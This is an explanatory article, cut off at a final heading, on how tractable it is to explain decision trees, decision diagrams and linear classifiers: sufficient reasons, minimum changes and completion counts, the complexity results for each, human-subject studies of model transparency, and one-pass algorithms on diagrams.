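# How far decision trees, decision diagrams and linear classifiers can be inspected

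## The three kinds of model and the questions asked of them

Decision trees, binary decision diagrams and linear classifiers are three ways of writing down a rule that sorts cases into two classes. A bank might use such a rule to approve or refuse loans, and a hospital might use one to choose patients for a further test. People often call these models transparent because anyone can read their parts, such as the tests in a tree or the weight a linear classifier gives each feature of a case. People usually contrast them with large neural networks, whose millions or billions of weights mean little to a reader.

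Someone refused a loan by a model may want to know which facts settled the decision, or how small a change would have reversed it. The model and the applicant's details fully determine the answers to both questions, but finding those answers can take far longer than reading the model, even when every part of it is visible. For many combinations of model and question, computer scientists have worked out whether a fast method exists. Their results depend on exactly how the models, the questions and "fast" are defined.

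### The models

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, gave definitions that later papers reuse. An *instance* is a full list of feature values, each 0 or 1. A model is a function that takes an instance and returns 0 or 1, and it *accepts* the instance if it returns 1. A numerical fact such as age has to be entered as a yes/no feature, such as "over 40". This is a real restriction, but milder than it looks. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, also use 0/1 features and note that many of their results carry over to real-valued ones.

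The rule "at least two of the three features x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1" accepts four of the eight possible instances: (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). All three kinds of model can express this rule.

A **decision tree** is a tree of tests on single features, with a class at every leaf. To classify an instance, start at the root, look up the feature tested there, follow the branch for its value, and carry on until a leaf gives the answer. No path tests the same feature twice. For the two-of-three rule the tree needs five test nodes:

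| Node | Feature tested | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (root) | x₁ | go to B | go to C |
| B | x₂ | answer 0 | go to D |
| C | x₂ | go to E | answer 1 |
| D | x₃ | answer 0 | answer 1 |
| E | x₃ | answer 0 | answer 1 |

Nodes D and E are duplicates. When an instance reaches either of them, exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and the value of x₃ determines the result. A tree needs both copies because its branches never rejoin.

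A **free binary decision diagram** (FBDD) drops that requirement. It is a graph of tests whose branches may merge again, still with no feature tested twice on any path; "free" refers to this last condition. Merging D and E leaves four test nodes:

| Node | Feature tested | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (root) | x₁ | go to B | go to C |
| B | x₂ | answer 0 | go to D |
| C | x₂ | go to D | answer 1 |
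| D | x₃ | answer 0 | answer 1 |

Every decision tree is an FBDD without merged nodes. If all paths test the features in the same order, as they do here, the diagram is an **ordered binary decision diagram** (OBDD). Trees often test features in different orders on different paths. For example, a tree for the same function could test x₂ before x₃ when x₁ is 0, and x₃ before x₂ when x₁ is 1. That tree would be an FBDD but not an OBDD.

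A **perceptron**, or linear classifier, has no tests and no paths. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the sum reaches a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

Features that count against acceptance have negative weights. Barceló and colleagues use a bias b = −t in place of the threshold t, and test whether the sum plus b is at least 0. For the two-of-three rule, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and the threshold is 2.

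| Instances | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 3 | 1 |

The choice of format hardly matters with three features, but it matters a great deal with twenty-one. For example, to represent "at least eleven of the twenty-one features are 1", a perceptron needs twenty-one weights of 1 and a threshold of 11. An ordered diagram can test the features one by one and track only how many 1s and 0s there have been so far, which takes 11 × 11 = 121 test nodes. A decision tree needs at least 705,432 leaves. The path for an instance with exactly eleven 1s must test all eleven of them, because otherwise changing an untested 1 to 0 would wrongly leave the answer at 1. Two different instances with exactly eleven 1s therefore can't share a leaf, and there are 352,716 such instances. The same argument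 for instances with exactly eleven 0s gives another 352,716 leaves.

Trees and diagrams can also have an advantage over perceptrons. They can express every function on 0/1 features, though the tree or diagram may be large. No perceptron can express "exactly one of two features is 1", which a tree can express with three test nodes. The perceptron's threshold would have to be above 0, because the output must be 0 when both features are 0, and each weight alone would have to reach that threshold. The two weights together would then exceed it, so the perceptron would wrongly output 1 when both features are 1.

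Every claim about speed is relative to the size of the model, so size needs a definition. Barceló and colleagues measure trees and diagrams by the number of edges, which is ten for the two-of-three tree and eight for the diagram. They measure perceptrons by the number of binary digits in the weights and the bias, so a weight of one million adds about twenty to the size of the model.

Learning programs grow decision trees from labelled examples. The program picks the feature that best separates the two classes, splits the examples on it, and repeats this on each branch. Decision diagrams come from circuit design, where engineers need to check that a circuit computes the function it should. Randal Bryant introduced the ordered kind in *Graph-based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), building on earlier diagrams by Lee and Akers. He noted that some functions need a graph exponential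 in the number of features, but that many functions from typical applications do not. Barceló and colleagues define the perceptron, the simplest neural unit, as a neural network with no hidden layers.

People rarely train FBDDs for practical tasks such as approving loans. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), an overview of explanation problems, lists trees and perceptrons among the "classic" machine learning models and FBDDs among the less popular but more general ones. FBDDs are useful to theorists because of this generality. A fast method for FBDDs also works on every decision tree, and a proof that a question is hard for trees shows that it is hard for FBDDs too.

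### The questions

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that lets a machine reject papers, and an author who demands an explanation. The editor could describe a minimum change by saying that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the paper accepted. A sufficient reason would be that the machine rejects any paper of more than ten pages in a font below 11 points, whatever else it contains. A count of completions would show that only one in twenty papers that cite nothing from the journal is accepted. The count is the best place to start because, in a small example, the other two can be read from it.

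A *partial instance* has some values left open, as in (1,?,?). Its *completions* are all the ways of filling in the open values, here (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). **Counting completions** means finding how many of them the model accepts. The two-of-three rule accepts three of these four. The next table gives this count for every partial instance made by keeping some values of (1,1,1) or (1,0,1) and leaving the rest open.

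| Values kept | Completions accepted, from (1,1,1) | Completions accepted, from (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| x₁ | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| x₂ | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| x₃ | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

A count of "3 of 4" means a 75% chance of acceptance only if the open features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Real features seldom meet these conditions; people with high incomes, for example, own homes more often than others. Bassan and colleagues define the count a little differently, as the share of completions that keep the model's original answer. The two definitions give the same share for an accepted instance, but for a rejected one the two shares add up to 1. For example, if we keep only x₁ from the rejected instance (1,0,0), the model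 accepts three of the four completions, so only one in four keeps the answer 0.

A **sufficient reason** for the model's answer on an instance is a set of that instance's feature values that guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take. Some papers call this a *weak abductive explanation*. The model accepts both (1,1,1) and (1,0,1), so their sufficient reasons are the rows of the table in which the model accepts every completion. The instance (1,1,1) has four sufficient reasons, which are each pair of its values and all three together. The instance (1,0,1) has two, which are the values of x₁ and x₃ together and all three values. The full instance is always a sufficient reason, so people look for small ones.

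A sufficient reason can be "small" in two senses, and the difference matters a good deal for how hard the search is. A **minimal sufficient reason**, also called an *abductive explanation* or *PI-explanation*, is one that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. A **shortest sufficient reason** has the fewest features of all. In the two-of-three example, the minimal reasons are also the shortest. The instance (1,1,1) has three, each a pair of features, and (1,0,1) has only the pair x₁, x₃. This changes if the rule becomes "x₁ is 1, or both x₂ and x₃ are 1". On (1,1,1), the value of x₁ alone is then the shortest sufficient reason. The values of x₂ and x₃ together are also a minimal reason, since neither is sufficient alone, but this reason is twice as long. Anyone who starts from the full instance and drops features one at a time, keeping the reason sufficient, ends up with one or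 the other depending on which feature they try first.

A **nearly sufficient reason** fixes the answer for at least a stated share of completions, written δ in the papers, rather than for all of them. With δ = 0.75, the value of x₁ alone is a nearly sufficient reason for both (1,1,1) and (1,0,1). The value of x₂ alone is one for (1,1,1) but not for (1,0,1), where only a quarter of the completions get the same answer.

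The **minimum change** is the smallest number of features that must be flipped to change the model's answer. From (1,1,1) it is 2, because a single flip still leaves two 1s. From (1,0,1) it is 1, because flipping either x₁ or x₃ changes the answer. Flipping x₂ doesn't, since it produces (1,1,1). The two instances get the same answer and have equally short reasons, but (1,0,1) is closer to the decision boundary.

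In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose modification can change the model's prediction. Bassan and colleagues point out that a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside it are not a contrastive reason, since the set then fixes the prediction however the others change. They also show that a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when flipping it alone changes the prediction. This holds for x₁ and x₃ in (1,0,1) but for no feature in (1,1,1), so no single feature was needed for that prediction.

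### What "hard" means

Each column of the table above took 27 evaluations of the model, one for every completion in every row. A model with n features needs 3ⁿ evaluations. For thirty features, a modest number for a loan application, that is about 206 trillion. All the questions above can be answered by brute force in this way, so it matters whether a cleverer method can avoid the exponential growth.

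A method is usually considered fast if it runs in **polynomial time**, meaning that its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. Doubling the input makes a cubic method eight times slower, whereas a method that takes 3ⁿ steps for n features becomes three times slower with each added feature. P is the class of yes/no problems that have a polynomial-time method. A question about a model is *tractable* if some method answers it in time polynomial in the size of the written-out model. The limit on steps therefore grows with the model, and is large for a tree with 705,432 leaves.

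The finer classes also concern yes/no problems, so researchers restate the questions with a number k, for example by asking whether flipping at most k features can change the answer. Little is lost by this, because if the yes/no version of minimum change is hard, finding the smallest change is hard too, and where Barceló and colleagues found a fast method for the yes/no version, they note that it can also produce the change itself.

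**NP** contains the problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that anyone can check in polynomial time. If flipping k features changes the model's answer, the flipped instance is the proof, and anyone can check it by running the model on it. Finding the proof may be harder. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups.

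**coNP** is the counterpart of NP for questions where a "no" has a short proof. One such question is whether a given set of values is a sufficient reason. If it isn't, a single completion with the other answer proves it. A "yes" is a claim about all the completions, so no single instance can establish it.

The **second level of the polynomial hierarchy** contains questions that nest one of these two kinds inside the other. An example is whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features, meaning a set of at most k features for which every completion gets the same answer. Even checking a given set may be a coNP problem. Formally, this class, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains the problems that would be in NP given instant answers to NP questions. Its counterpart, Π₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "for every … there is …".

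**#P**, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of problems that involve counting proofs rather than deciding whether one exists. One example is counting the completions that a model accepts. Theorists widely believe that #P is harder than the whole second level.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Barceló and colleagues prove that, for ordinary neural networks with several layers, minimum change is NP-complete, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, deciding whether a sufficient reason of at most k features exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and counting completions is #P-complete. These results hold even when all the network's weights are visible. For trees, diagrams and single perceptrons, some of these problems are in P and others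 remain hard.

A question is hard for a kind of model if no method can answer it quickly for every model of that kind as the models get larger. It may still be easy to answer for a particular model. The two-of-three rule, for example, is a decision tree, and a person can answer every question about it in a few minutes, including the ones that are hard for trees in general. Fortnow makes the same point about the field as a whole, that problems could be hard in theory even if solvers work fine on the ones people care about.

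All these results also depend on the assumption that P differs from NP, which remains unproved. If P equalled NP, then coNP and the second level would also equal P, but nobody knows whether #P problems would become solvable in polynomial time too. Few theorists expect P to equal NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in October 2026, then raised it by a point in November after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

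The October drop followed the refutation of a common assumption about hard problems. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula, needs time exponential in its number of variables n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm from OpenAI that refuted this. It decides such formulas, and even counts their solutions, in time about 2 to a power proportional to n · log log n / √(log n). That power grows slightly more slowly than n, so the algorithm takes less than exponential time but still far more than polynomial time. "Hard" should therefore be taken to mean that nobody knows a polynomial-time method, not that exponential time is unavoidable. The speed-up does not extend to all of NP. It brings nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list so that they add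 up to a given total. This limit is relevant to perceptrons, which add up a selection of their weights.

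## What it means to call these models transparent

Calling a decision tree transparent can mean any of three things, which Lipton (2016) distinguished in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* after finding that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. A model has **simulatability** if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the answer in reasonable time. It has **decomposability** if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A learning procedure has **algorithmic transparency** if people understand how it behaves and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

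### Lipton's senses applied to three models

A small tree, a large tree and a large perceptron fare quite differently:

| Sense | Tree with 10 tests | Tree with 1,000 tests | Perceptron with 300 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | For one case, but not as a whole | Barely, even for one case |
| Decomposability | Yes, if the features mean something | Yes, on the same condition | Partly, because each weight depends on which other features the model has |
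| Algorithmic transparency | Simple procedure, few guarantees | Simple procedure, few guarantees | Strong guarantees for the usual training methods |

A tree with 10 tests has 11 leaves and fits on a page. A tree with 1,000 tests has 1,001 leaves, but if it is well balanced, no path has more than ten tests. A clerk could use it to classify an applicant in a minute and still not know which applicants it accepts overall. Lipton noticed this difference between tree size and path length, and suggested that simulatability may have two versions, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction. The perceptron has no short paths, so if half of its 300 features are 1, the clerk has to add up 150 weights, which takes 25 minutes at ten seconds each.

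Lipton did not specify how long a "reasonable time" is, but argued that human capacity is so limited that the exact length matters little. He concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable trees therefore have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models that still uses Lipton's three senses, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

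Size matters much less for decomposability. A test such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" is as clear in a tree of 1,000 tests as in a tree of ten. But the features must mean something to the reader, so a model built on anonymous or heavily processed features is not decomposable, however small it is. Weights, which people often read as the strength of a feature's link with the answer, also can't be interpreted without knowing what else is in the model. Lipton points out that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

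A model can also be hard to understand even when each of its parts is clear. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a tree that has to learn the boundary y = x. The tree splits this simple boundary into many if-then rules, which are as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income is at least as large as their debt, with both in whole thousands from 1 to 100. A linear classifier needs only the weights 1 and −1. A tree with tests like "income over 40" needs at least 199 leaves. An applicant with income and debt of 40 cannot share a leaf with one whose income and debt are 50, because that leaf would also approve someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 50. The 100 cases in which income equals debt therefore need 100 separate leaves, and a similar argument for the cases in which income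 falls just short gives another 99. Each test in this tree is easy to read, but none of them compares income with debt, which is the lender's actual rule.

Not everyone treats the three senses as independent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, requires a simulatable model to be decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. By that definition, a tree with ten tests on anonymous features isn't simulatable, even though a person could easily work through it by hand. Lipton's version seems more useful here because it distinguishes properties that a model can have separately.

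Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency. Lipton notes that people understand the shape of a linear model's error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new datasets. This holds, under mild conditions, for standard methods such as logistic regression. The original perceptron learning rule can reach different solutions depending on the order of the examples, because it stops at the first set of weights that makes no errors. Programs that grow a tree one split at a time are easy to follow but may not produce the smallest or most accurate tree. Some newer programs, such as GOSDT, search for a provably minimal tree instead.

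A model can have these properties and still be hard to read, as a recent lending example shows. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from a model that predicts loan default by multiplying 42 features together, each raised to a fitted power. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the model is close to a linear classifier with 42 weights. They remark that nothing in the equation is hidden, yet it is cumbersome to inspect and communicate. They then cut it down to a rule with seven features, which predicts default when, for instance, the time since the last payment is long and the last payment is small. Across four financial datasets, dropping the weaker features barely reduced predictive performance. In a human assessment, people found the simpler forms more readable, though finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different ones.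 But as the rules were simplified, their ranking of applicants could diverge from the original model's faster than their accuracy fell. A bank can honestly show applicants the short rule if it decides with that rule, but if it decides with the long equation, the short rule describes a different model.

### What people manage in experiments

Researchers can test whether people can simulate a model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a high risk score from a machine. The attorney may want to verify the score and to argue about how it would change if a fact about the client were slightly different. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that turns its weighted sum into a probability)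 and a small neural network. Participants ran each model on one input, then gave the model's output after one feature was changed. The analysis covers the 930 who reported full effort and passed an addition check. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
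| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The order fits the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to follow than neural networks. However, logistic regression did not significantly beat the network on the first task, and answers for the network after the change were no better than guesses.

More than a fifth of the participants got the tree wrong, and over a third got the linear model wrong even with the whole calculation laid out line by line. The models were small, with between two and five features, and the neural network had a single hidden layer of three units. Slack and colleagues had planned a ten-feature version but dropped it because pilot participants took too long. For trees, accuracy fell as the number of elementary operations rose. One of their example trees took 17 operations to reach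 a leaf at depth five and 32 at depth ten.

The result for logistic regression probably understates how well people would do with a perceptron. Participants had to put the weighted sum through a formula with an exponent and check whether the result reached 0.5, which is equivalent to checking whether the sum was at least 0. They might have made fewer mistakes without the formula, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they could have managed 300 weights.

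In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied what people gain from seeing inside a linear model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The main design varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

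In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The researchers had not registered this comparison as a hypothesis in advance, but a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. Although people were better at predicting the clear two-feature model, they followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box. On average, they would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

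Transparency also made one kind of error harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, laypeople who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The effect did not appear in a third experiment, in which 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It appeared again in a fourth, with 800 participants, but not among those who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They also acknowledge that transparency helped them as researchers, because seeing the weight on bathrooms made it easy to design the misleading apartment.

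Both of these studies are several years old, but newer work has found similar results. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on two datasets with six features each. Participants saw a tree of depth two or three, three or six linear weights, or a mixture. With the tree in view, people correctly predicted the machine's answer in 79% of trials on mushrooms and 75% on wine. When they had to remember the tree, accuracy fell to 64% on both. People who had studied weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Which format worked better depended on the data. On mushrooms with the explanation in view, people were 79% accurate with trees and 66% with weights, while on wine from memory they were 64% accurate with trees and 72% with weights.

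Participants found it much harder to change the machine's answer than to predict it. When asked to alter one feature of a wine so that the answer would switch, they succeeded in 44% of trials with weights and 27% with trees. However, the tree and the weights were approximations of a neural network, and the network's answer determined whether an attempt succeeded. A participant could correctly cross a threshold in the tree and still fail because the network's boundary was elsewhere. The gap between the two tasks therefore reflects both the difficulty people had and the mismatch between the network and its approximations.

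A model that is easy to run by hand may still be hard to judge, correct or dispute. Predicting a model's answers is only one part of understanding it, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) acknowledges about its own experiment. Only some of its participants reached high accuracy, even with fully correct explanations of a simple rule. Results can also change with the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate.

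### Transparency as speed of computation

A computer can run a thousand-node tree or a perceptron with 300 weights instantly, so human limits on arithmetic matter less if people let a program answer their questions about a model. The important limit is then how fast a program can answer them. Barceló and colleagues based a definition on this. For a given question, such as minimum change, one class of models is *strictly more c-interpretable* than another (the "c" stands for complexity) if the question lies in some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. The claim that the second complexity class is strictly larger rests on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

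The next table sets their results for multilayer networks, described earlier, beside those for FBDDs and perceptrons.

| Question | FBDDs | Perceptrons | Neural networks with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
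| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision trees have the same entries as FBDDs. The fast methods for FBDDs also work on trees, and Barceló and colleagues prove the one hardness result directly for trees.

All four questions are easier to answer for FBDDs than for multilayer networks. Three are easier for perceptrons than for multilayer networks, and counting is equally hard for both. This agrees with the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Neither trees nor perceptrons are easier on every question. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is fast for perceptrons and NP-hard for trees, while counting completions is fast for trees and #P-hard for perceptrons. A perceptron would therefore be better for a refused applicant who wants the shortest possible reason, and a tree for an auditor who wants to know what share of some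 group the model accepts.

The definition compares whole classes of model, so it cannot distinguish a tree of ten tests from a tree of 1,000, which is the distinction that matters most for simulatability. It also measures speed against the size of the written-out model, which favours formats that need a lot of space. The earlier rule "at least eleven of the twenty-one features are 1" shows the effect. Its smallest tree has over 1.4 million nodes, counting tests and leaves, and a program that counts accepted instances by visiting each node once has to make that many visits. With the perceptron, trying every instance takes about 2.1 million evaluations. Here the tractable format hardly beats brute force on the intractable one. (For this rule nobody needs either method, since by symmetry it accepts exactly half of all instances.)

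Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, proposed a different measure: take a fixed list of questions and count how many are tractable for each kind of model. Their list has nine questions. Three of them ask for explanations of a single decision:

- find one minimal sufficient reason
- list the closest instances that get the other answer
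- list the "minimum-cardinality explanations" of the decision

The other six help a user to check whether the model behaves as expected:

- count the instances in a class
- list the instances in a class
- decide whether some feature values are mandatory, or forbidden, for a class
- decide whether a feature is irrelevant to a class
- decide whether raising a feature can ever push an instance out of its class
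- find how far the members of a class can lie from a typical example

The question about raising a feature matters in lending, for example, because a bank that grants a loan to someone without a high income should not refuse the same person after a pay rise. Some questions ask for a list, which may be exponentially long. For these, the program must take at most polynomial time between one item and the next.

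Decision trees scored nine out of nine, while the other six families in the comparison scored zero: decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, two kinds of neural network, and formulas in disjunctive normal form (alternative conditions joined by "or").

This perfect score doesn't contradict the NP-complete entry for trees in the table above, because that entry concerns shortest sufficient reasons, while the list includes minimum-cardinality explanations. Audemard and colleagues define a minimum-cardinality explanation as an instance in the same class that keeps as few of the original 1s as possible and adds none. If a model accepts an instance when x₁ and x₂ are equal, the minimum-cardinality explanation for (1,1) is (0,0), which the model also accepts and which has no 1s. The shortest sufficient reason consists of both values, because neither guarantees the answer alone. Trees would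 have fallen one point short of a perfect score if the list had included the shortest sufficient reason.

A score out of nine therefore depends heavily on what the list includes. It also can't be used to compare trees with perceptrons, because Audemard and colleagues considered only families that can express every function on 0/1 features, which excludes perceptrons.

Decision lists score zero on this measure, yet some are easy to read. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule gives the answer. Audemard and colleagues use one to recognise common hollyhocks. A plant with deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves is a hollyhock; otherwise, a plant without deciduous foliage isn't; otherwise, a plant with large flowers and a light green stem is; anything else isn't. These four rules are easy to follow. The hardness concerns long lists with arbitrary conditions,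 for which no fast method can exist unless P = NP. Audemard and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole family as "poorly intelligible", which seems an odd description of the hollyhock list, though it is fair for the worst lists.

### Objections to the complexity measure

The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper by Barceló and colleagues and published the reviews alongside it. One reviewer made the basic objection that the paper linked interpretability to complexity by definition, without examining whether the link was adequate. The reviewer considered interpretability inherently subjective and suggested looking for a correlation instead. Barceló and colleagues concede much of this. They do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one, they note that most definitions refer to human beings, and they present their work as a study of how a formal notion correlates with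 folk wisdom. They also admit that the ranking depends on which questions one picks.

Another reviewer doubted that finding a shortest sufficient reason was a good test, and gave a counterexample. Consider a rule with no negations, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₅)", or a much longer one of the same form. People would find such a rule easy to read. If the rule accepts an instance, the shortest reason is the shortest bracket whose features are all 1. If it rejects an instance, a reason has to include a 0 from every bracket, and choosing as few 0s as possible is NP-hard, because the same 0 may appear in several brackets. The reviewer took this difference as evidence against the measure, but it could equally be evidence that some questions about a readable rule are hard to answer.

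The experiments with people don't settle which view is right, because they tested different tasks. Running a model on one input takes polynomial time for trees, perceptrons and neural networks alike, so the complexity measure doesn't distinguish them on the task where Slack and colleagues found the clearest advantage for trees. None of the participants had to count completions or find a shortest reason. The closest match is the wine task of Bin Rawshan and colleagues, a restricted version of minimum change. Computers solve minimum change quickly for both trees and perceptrons, but people usually failed the wine task with either format. It seems safer to treat ease for people and ease for computers as separate properties, and to say which one a claim of transparency refers to.

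### Should people just use simple models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for using transparent models in high-stakes decisions, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin objected to training an opaque model and then producing a separate, simpler explanation of it. If the explanation always agreed with the model, it could replace the model, so it must be wrong in some cases, and readers cannot know which. The experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues illustrates this worry. Their trees were designed to disagree with the neural network in one trial out of ten, and participants could not tell from a tree alone when this would happen. Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretability reduces accuracy, at least for tables of data with meaningful features, where simple models often do about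 as well as complicated ones.

In *No Silver Bullet: Interpretable ML Models Must Be Explained* (2023), Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev argued that a reason read straight off an interpretable model can be longer than necessary. For instance, the path through a decision tree may include tests that were not needed to determine the answer. A program has to compute a reason with nothing superfluous in it, for a tree as much as for a neural network.

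The two positions are more compatible than the titles suggest. Rudin addresses which model to use, while Marques-Silva and Ignatiev address what people still need once they have chosen one. Rudin's main complaint does not apply to the reasons they want, because a program derives those reasons from the model and they hold whatever values the other features take. The choice of model affects how long this takes. For a tree or a perceptron, checking whether a set of values is a sufficient reason takes polynomial time, so a program can quickly find a minimal one by trying to drop each feature in turn, which takes thirty checks for an applicant with thirty features. For a neural network with several layers, the same check is coNP-complete.

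## Answering questions about trees and diagrams in one pass from the leaves

On a decision tree or an FBDD, a program can count completions, find a minimum change and check a sufficient reason with essentially the same procedure. The program gives each leaf a value, then works upwards, computing each node's value from those of the two nodes directly below it. The value at the root is the answer. Only the starting values and the rule for combining them depend on the question. The program handles each node once, so a diagram with twice as many nodes takes about twice as long.

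### Counting completions

For counting, the value of a node is the share of all instances that would end at answer 1 if they started from that node. A leaf with answer 1 has the value 1, and a leaf with answer 0 has the value 0. At a test node, half of the instances take each branch, so its value is the average of the two values below. For the two-of-three diagram, starting with the lowest node, this gives:

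| Node | If 0 | If 1 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (tests x₃) | answer 0 | answer 1 | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 |
| B (tests x₂) | answer 0 | go to D | (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 |
| C (tests x₂) | go to D | answer 1 | (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 |
| A (root, tests x₁) | go to B | go to C | (1/4 + 3/4)/2 = 1/2 |

Half of the eight instances is 4, as expected. For a partial instance, the program copies the value from the matching branch at each node that tests a known feature, instead of averaging. With x₁ = 1, node A copies 3/4 from node C, so the rule accepts three of the four completions of (1,?,?).

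Shares are easier to work with than raw counts because some branches skip features. Node C sends every instance with x₂ = 1 straight to answer 1 without testing x₃, so that branch covers both values of x₃. A program that added up raw counts would have to correct for this, but one that averaged shares would not. The average can also be weighted. If 30% of applicants own a home, a node that tests home ownership can give its branches weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The features still have to be independent, but they no longer have to be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

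The speed comes from storing each node's value and reusing it. The ordered diagram for "at least eleven of the twenty-one features are 1" has 121 test nodes but 705,432 paths from the root to a leaf. A program that followed the paths one by one would do thousands of times more work.

### Finding the minimum change

For minimum change, the value of a node is the number of flips needed to get from there to the other answer. Leaves with the other answer have the value 0, and leaves with the instance's present answer have the value ∞, because no flip can help once the instance has arrived there. At a test node, the program can follow the instance's own branch for free or take the other branch at the cost of one flip, and it picks the cheaper option:

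flips(node) = min( flips(own branch), 1 + flips(other branch) )

The model accepts (1,1,1), so the aim is to reach answer 0.

| Node | Own branch | Other branch | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | answer 1: ∞ | answer 0: 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| B | D: 1 | answer 0: 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| C | answer 1: ∞ | D: 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| A | C: 2 | B: 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The minimum change is 2. To find which features to flip, the program goes back down from the root and repeats the choices that gave the minimum. Here, ties at A and B lead to three equally close instances: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). For (1,0,1), node B has the value 0 because the instance's own branch there leads directly to answer 0. One flip is then enough to reach the other answer from node A.

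This is a shortest-path problem in which the instance's own branches have length 0 and all others have length 1. The lengths can also vary between features. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* points out that how much a change should count depends heavily on the domain. A bank could set a greater length for paying off a debt than for opening a savings account, and an infinite length for features that an applicant cannot change. The same pass from the leaves would then find the change with the smallest total length.

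### Checking a sufficient reason

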